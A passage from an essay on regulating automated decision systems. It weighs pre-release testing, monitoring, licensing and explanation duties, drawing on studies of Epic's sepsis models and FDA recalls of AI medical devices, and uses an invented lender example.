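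The best-known outside test of Epic's sepsis model dates from 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan reported an AUC of 0.63, compared with Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as accepting that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used a definition they considered more meaningful to patients and a different time of onset. If release had required an AUC of at least 0.75, the model would have passed under Epic's definition and failed under Michigan's.

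The model's results differed at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. These associations between hospitals don't identify which factor caused the poor results, but they do show that a test in one hospital is weak evidence of how the model will perform in another.

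#### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
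| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version beat the old one on every measure at every site, and both versions scored the same patients, so this is good evidence that prediction improved. But at least 74 per cent of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. The second row also shows why a threshold that works at one site may not work at another. Michigan misses 40 per cent of cases at its threshold of 14, and would have missed more at Emory's threshold of 37.

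The study did not measure whether the model saved lives, and it can't show that the first version led to any deaths. When the model misses a case of sepsis, the patient is harmed only if the staff miss it too. A false alert mainly wastes time, though nurses who get 35 alerts for each case may start to ignore them. TechTarget reports a meta-analysis with similarly modest results for Epic's prediction tools in general, including those for unplanned transfers to intensive care.

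### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices face something closer to a real conformity test, since the FDA has to clear most of them before sale. However, the usual route, which compares a new device with an existing one, does not require the manufacturer to test the new device prospectively on people. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records as of November 2024.

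Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 per cent, had been through a recall. Together they accounted for 182 recall events, because a device can have several. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of them. Manufacturers began 79 of the recalls, or 43.4 per cent, within a year of clearance, which is about twice the rate for all devices that took the same route. (That doesn't mean that 43 per cent of AI devices fail in their first year. About 97 per cent got through it without a recall.)

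Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's public summaries mentioned any clinical validation. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about 2 for those with some.

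The study shows only an association between a lack of clinical testing and recalls, so testing might not have prevented these recalls. Manufacturers that skip clinical tests may also be careless in other ways. A recall also requires somebody to notice a fault, so a widely used device may have more recalls than an equally faulty one that few hospitals use. That could help explain why publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls, though Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may also play a part. Some devices may also have been validated even though their summaries don't mention it.

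Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found more recalls among devices whose records lacked information about clinical studies. They examined 903 FDA-authorised devices, many of which must also be among Lee's 950, so their result supports Lee's but is not independent of it. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers in Lee's study, without disputing any particular figure.

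Regulators can still use the association as an easy way to decide what to inspect first. Our lender's regulator could start with lenders that have never tested their formula on actual repayments.

### Monitoring and retesting

A test measures how one version of a system performs on one set of cases, and both can change after release. The cases differ when a provider sells the system to a new hospital or region, and they also change over time. If our lender tested its formula during a boom and unemployment then doubles, people who score 400 may default far more often than before, even if the formula stays the same.

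The system itself can also change which cases are counted. Wong and colleagues explain that sepsis alerts may lead doctors to order more blood cultures and antibiotics. Researchers identify sepsis partly from those orders, so the alerts could make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates at the four sites stayed close to their earlier levels, which suggests the effect was small there.

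An update to an AI system can fix one problem and worsen another. In Amsterdam, reweighting by nationality widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. A provider should therefore rerun the whole test after an update, including the measures the update wasn't meant to improve, and use recent cases as well as the original ones. Old versions can also stay in use after a better one is released. In August 2025, nearly three years after Epic released its second model, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

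#### Running a system silently

A hospital or lender can test a system on its own current cases without letting the output affect anyone. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested Epic's second model this way at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the United States. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but staff never saw the scores.

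The researchers calculated the model's accuracy each week and found no drift. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. At one plausible threshold, only about 11 per cent of flagged visits involved sepsis. The hospitals could therefore decide whether they had enough staff to handle the false alarms before the alerts went live. But less than six months is a short time to look for drift, and a silent run can't show how people will react to the alerts.

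#### What a lender could watch

After release, our lender can monitor three things:

- The applications. If the average debt ratio rises from 30 to 38 per cent, the lender can see it within weeks. This is a warning, but doesn't prove that the formula has become less accurate.
- The decisions. A sudden rise in refusals for one group is also visible at once, and may come from a fault in the data as well as from a real change.
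- The outcomes. Defaults are the best evidence, but they take months or years to appear.

Outcomes also vary by chance, so the lender needs a rule for when to act. Suppose it approves 400 loans a month and expects 4 per cent, or 16, to default. If it investigates whenever a month's loans produce 24 or more defaults, it will have a false alarm in about 3 per cent of months. If the true rate rises to 6 per cent, each month has only about an even chance of triggering an investigation, and the lender may find out a year after it made the loans. Combining several months' results makes detection more reliable but slower.

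Default figures miss the good applicants whom the lender refuses, unless it keeps approving a random sample of people below 400, as it could for its tests. Monitoring also can't help the first people whom a fault affects. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, goes further in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, saying that one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. That seems too strong, because Amsterdam's tests before the pilot did find a real bias, although they missed the one that mattered in the end.

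#### Being able to stop

An alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. The manufacturer would then have to show that the device still works, whereas now the regulator has to discover a fault. A lender's permission to use a formula could lapse in the same way after two years.

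Stopping an AI system is also easier for some users than for others. Amsterdam could shelve its model because caseworkers still knew how to do the job. The four health systems in Wong's study depended on their alerts for patient care, so they could not switch them off even long enough to run both versions of Epic's model silently. A rule that includes a power to halt a system should also require the deployer to keep a way of working without it, and to test that fallback before it is needed.

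## Choosing one duty or combining both

Legislators who demand thorough tests, a letter for every applicant and constant monitoring may get all three done badly, because each takes money and staff. Four questions help to decide which duty matters most for a particular kind of decision:

1. Can anyone state in advance what a right decision would be? A test needs a definition to measure against. Without one, someone has to look at the reasons in each case.
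2. Will most errors be in the data about one person, in the model, or in the rule? Affected people can find errors in their own files, but faults in a model or a rule usually show up only across many cases.
3. Can anyone undo the harm? If not, even a perfect explanation arrives too late.
4. Will affected people act? They have to know about the decision, and have the time and confidence to object.

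The answers often conflict, as they do for these four decisions:

| | Loan refusal | Diagnostic tool | Hiring filter | Benefit decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision known in advance? | Partly: repayment, but only for people who got a loan | Mostly: a biopsy or the course of the illness settles it | Hardly: employers disagree about what a good employee is | Yes: the law states who is entitled |
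| Likeliest error | Data in one file | Model, for some kinds of patient | Model or rule, copied from past hiring | Data or rule |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Usually, if the lender acts quickly | Often not | Rarely: someone else has the job | Partly: back pay doesn't make up for months without money |
| Will people act? | Some will | Rarely: patients can't tell | Rarely: many don't know software scored them | Many can't |
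| Main duty | Explanation that includes the inputs, plus a test of the rule | Test | Test by group, with published results | Legal check and test first, then an explanation that includes the calculation |

An example from Robbins (2019), *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, fits the diagnostic column. Software that labels a mole malignant leads to a biopsy, and a doctor who judges moles by eye doesn't have to explain the judgement either. But the software does worse on dark skin, and only a test that compares skin tones would reveal that. Robbins mentions only the biopsy as a consequence, but if the software wrongly clears a malignant mole, the patient could die, which is a further reason for a strict test.

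The test of the hiring filter should include the recruiter who uses it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. A regulator who tested the two systems without recruiters would have preferred the one that led to worse decisions.

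Some decisions may not need explaining at all. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society generally expects an explanation when three conditions hold: the decision affects someone else, knowing about an error would be of some use, and there is reason to suspect one. A casino, for example, gains nothing from asking a roulette winner to explain the bet. A lender's refusal always meets the first two conditions, but the applicant may have no reason to suspect an error until she sees her file. This is a reason to send her the inputs to the decision without waiting for her to ask.

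### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and 2,000 of them are wrong. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Under an explanation duty, 10 per cent of the people it wronged ask for reasons, half of the explanations expose the error, and the lender corrects 60 per cent of those:

2,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 60 corrected decisions

A test that halves the error rate before release prevents 1,000 wrong decisions, but gives the remaining 1,000 people no remedy.

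Each wronged person has a 3 per cent chance of a correction, so the test does better than explanations if it removes more than 3 per cent of the errors. Even if all 2,000 wronged people asked for an explanation, the lender would correct only 600 decisions.

Explanation works much better if many errors have the same cause. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 errors come from one fault, such as counting a late bank transfer as a missed payment. After the first successful contest, the lender repairs the system and reopens its past cases, which corrects all 800. Individual contests correct 36 of the remaining 1,200.

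| Design | Errors prevented | Errors corrected later | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, one file at a time | 0 | 60 | 1,940 |
| Explanation, and the lender repairs the shared fault | 0 | 836 | 1,164 |
| Test alone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Both; the test finds the shared fault and 200 other errors | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |
| Both; the test misses the shared fault but halves the other errors | 600 | 818 | 582 |

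In the fourth row, adding explanation to the test corrects only 30 more decisions, but in the fifth, explanation makes up for what the test missed. The two duties therefore work best together when they catch different faults.

The jump from 60 to 836 depends partly on somebody exposing the shared fault. If each affected person has a 3 per cent chance of exposing it, at least one of 800 people is practically certain to do so. The chance falls to 78 per cent with 50 people and 26 per cent with 10. These figures assume that each person's chance is independent, but some faults, like the deduction for new jobs, are invisible to everyone they affect.

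The other assumption is that the lender does more than correct one file. If it corrected only that file, as the agency behind Robodebt did for years, it would be back at 60.

The test's figure is no more certain. A test that halves errors on old cases may reduce them much less on new ones, as Amsterdam's pilot showed. The individual correction rate could also be higher than 3 per cent. If 12 per cent of wronged borrowers appealed and 82 per cent of those won, the rates KFF found for US Medicare Advantage refusals, the lender would correct about 197 decisions instead of 60, still far below the test's 1,000.

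The table also counts a late correction as equal to a prevented error, which favours explanation requirements. A borrower who gets her loan nine months late is worse off than one who gets it on time.

### Licensing before use

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose making a high-risk system unlawful until its provider shows that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They argue that regulators who act only after harm often have far fewer resources than the companies they supervise, and that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business.

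Acting late can also hurt the people the regulator wants to protect. When Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, many users who had come to depend on it were distressed.

A licence can also depend on who will use the system. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research in which machine learning detected tiny tremors in people's mouse movements that may indicate Parkinson's disease. They would let a health care provider use the technique for early diagnosis, but refuse a licence to a company that meant to discriminate against the people it identified. Neither an accuracy test nor a faithful explanation would distinguish the two uses.

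Malgieri and Pasquale called the conformity assessment in the draft AI Act a "timid" form of licensing. They complained, among other things, that the public could not see the documents. They want providers to publish their justification, or a summary of it, so that people can use it to contest decisions. They see licensing as adding to later remedies, not replacing them. The final Act still falls some way short of licensing for our lender, which assesses its own system.

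In response to concerns about the burden on small companies, they suggest the law could start with systems that affect more than, say, a million people. But a start-up that scores students can also do serious damage, so they prefer lighter duties for small providers to full exemptions. They also concede that the existing standards bodies would need money and new powers to do the job.

I think it is harder to decide what counts as "accurate" or "appropriate". An outside authority would at least judge our lender's limit of 4 defaults in 100. But Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge that the grounds for refusing a licence still need work, and until someone settles them, the authority has to improvise.

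### Robbins's catch

Robbins objects to requiring AI systems in general to be explainable. Robbins argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the harm it can do, regardless of who or what makes it, so some systems should be judged on accuracy alone. One example is a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster.

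Robbins sees a catch-22 in using machine learning for decisions that do need an explanation, such as loan refusals. Somebody has to check that the system's reasons are acceptable, which requires knowing which reasons are acceptable. But a programmer who knew them could write them into ordinary software and wouldn't need machine learning. Robbins concludes that lenders should not use machine learning for these decisions.

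Our lender's formula would satisfy Robbins if the staff chose its weights by hand, but this condition is less strict than it seems. A lender can know that missed payments are an acceptable reason without knowing whether each one should lower the score by 20 points or 30, and a readable model can learn the amount from old loans. It is also easier to recognise a bad reason, such as the applicant's height, than to list every good one in advance.

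Robbins also thinks the explanation should mainly go to the person using the system, because an applicant can't judge whether a debt ratio of 45 justifies a refusal. Our applicant can't judge that rule, but she knows better than any expert that she has repaid the debt.

### Justifying the whole system

Gillis and Simons, who want institutions to justify their systems to regulators, think technical explanations of a model often leave out what people want to know. They imagine a driver who wakes up paralysed after a crash and receives a report about forces and molecules. The report is accurate, but the driver wants to know why the wheel came off a month after Ford had serviced the car.

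They list what a regulator should ask an institution, which must give reasons for each answer. For our lender, the questions come to roughly this:

- What is the scoring system for, and which company policies limit it?
- Why does it predict default and not something else?
- How did the lender choose and label its data, and did it consider other data?
- Why did it include these inputs and leave out others?
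- Where do staff have discretion, and how does that affect the results?

The question of whether to predict default could matter most. A lender concerned about its customers might instead predict who will fall into hardship while repaying. Neither an explanation of the 340 nor a test of the default rate would show that the lender had this option.

Requiring a company to justify its limit complements a conformity test. The test shows whether defaults stay below 4 in 100, while the regulator asks why the limit is 4 and why it applies to defaults at all. But a company that argues well can justify almost anything, so the regulator needs a standard for rejecting an answer. If the law did not define a good answer, any sanction would be hard to defend in court.

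### Reasons owed to a person

In all of these arguments, as in the invented figures, explanation is a means to something else. Some philosophers think institutions owe people reasons even if explaining decisions corrects no errors.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy". According to Buijsman, this includes being able to present one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes and unfairness. Buijsman also discusses related arguments from personal autonomy, the dignity of patients and the democratic legitimacy of power. On these views, even a correctly refused applicant has a claim to reasons, so a drafter who counted only the 60 corrections would leave out most of the people the duty covers.

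Vredenburgh's argument concerns hierarchical institutions that people cannot choose to avoid, so it is strongest for welfare benefits, where applicants have no other agency to apply to. It is weaker for loans if other lenders will consider the applicant, though this choice may not help much if the lenders all buy their credit scores from the same agency.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one, though they accept that explanations can sometimes serve important purposes. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people want are difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes.

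Buijsman replies that even someone who cares only about outcomes has reason to want explanations, because people use a system's output badly when they can't evaluate it. In one experiment, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time before they saw an AI system's answers and 53.9 per cent afterwards, although the system was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with it, they usually kept their own answer. But Buijsman concedes that common explanation methods have done little to improve such results, and that if an opaque system leads to better decisions, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it.

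Buijsman proposes changing what the AI system does. Humans should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system, so the system's output should not be close to that decision. For example, our lender could use a neural network to find payslips that don't match the application, and calculate the score with the one-line formula. The applicant would get a complete explanation, but the lender would lose any accuracy a better scoring model might have added.

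### Designs that combine the duties

A legislator doesn't have to choose between the duties, because each can supply evidence that the other needs.

The simplest combination is to test the explanations before release. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat the program that produces explanations as separate from the AI system, so a tester can count how often the two agree. They suggest a law could require a system to be explainable in a certain proportion of cases, or only in certain contexts, which would allow more complex logic in the few cases that need it.

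The release condition for our lender might be that at least 99 per cent of statements such as "we would have approved you with a debt ratio of 15" are true of the model. If about 300 test letters contained no false statements, the lender could be 95 per cent confident that the model met this condition. After release, the lender should check every letter before sending it, which takes only one extra run of the model for each change the letter mentions.

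The lender should also have to prove that it can reconstruct old decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that an AI system does not keep a record of its decisions unless someone designs it to. A tester could pick 100 past applications, rerun them with the stored inputs and model version, and require each score to match the original. If the lender fails, it can't reliably explain a refusal or investigate a complaint.

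Contested cases can improve the tests in turn. Suppose our applicant proves that her file contained another customer's missed payment. The lender should search for similar mix-ups and add her case to the tests that every new version must pass. It should keep such cases separate from the random sample it uses to estimate its error rate, because people who complain are not typical of all applicants.

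Some tests also need data that the decision must not use. A lender's model can infer sex or age from shopping habits, and the lender can't check for this without knowing its applicants' sex and age. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want the law to allow companies to collect such data, but only for checking the system. They worry that a clerk could otherwise combine the data with the system's recommendation.

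### What each duty costs

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel write that validation is often more cost-effective than explainability, but they give no figures. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that requiring explanations all the time could put smaller companies at a disadvantage, but they give no figures either.

The European Commission estimated the cost of conformity when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. For an average high-risk system worth €170,000, it expected meeting the requirements to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 and verification to cost another €3,000 to €7,500. These were the Commission's forecasts for its own proposal, and a company without a quality management system could face a much larger bill. The estimates don't cover the right to explanation in Article 86, which was not in the 2021 draft.

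Taken at face value, the two amounts add up to between €9,000 and €14,500. That is 9 to 14.5 cents per decision for a lender that makes 100,000 decisions with one version of its system, but €18 to €29 for one that makes 500. Explanation also has a fixed cost, for building the program that writes the letters, but the cost of answering questions and correcting files rises with every applicant who objects. A small lender with a readable formula may therefore find explanation cheaper, while a large one can spread the cost of a test over many decisions.

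Amsterdam's €500,000 is an actual cost, but it covers building and piloting the whole welfare model, and nobody has separated out the tests.

Licensing would add costs for the regulator. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that licence applicants should cover these costs through fees, as drug companies help to fund the FDA. They leave the size of the fees for later research.
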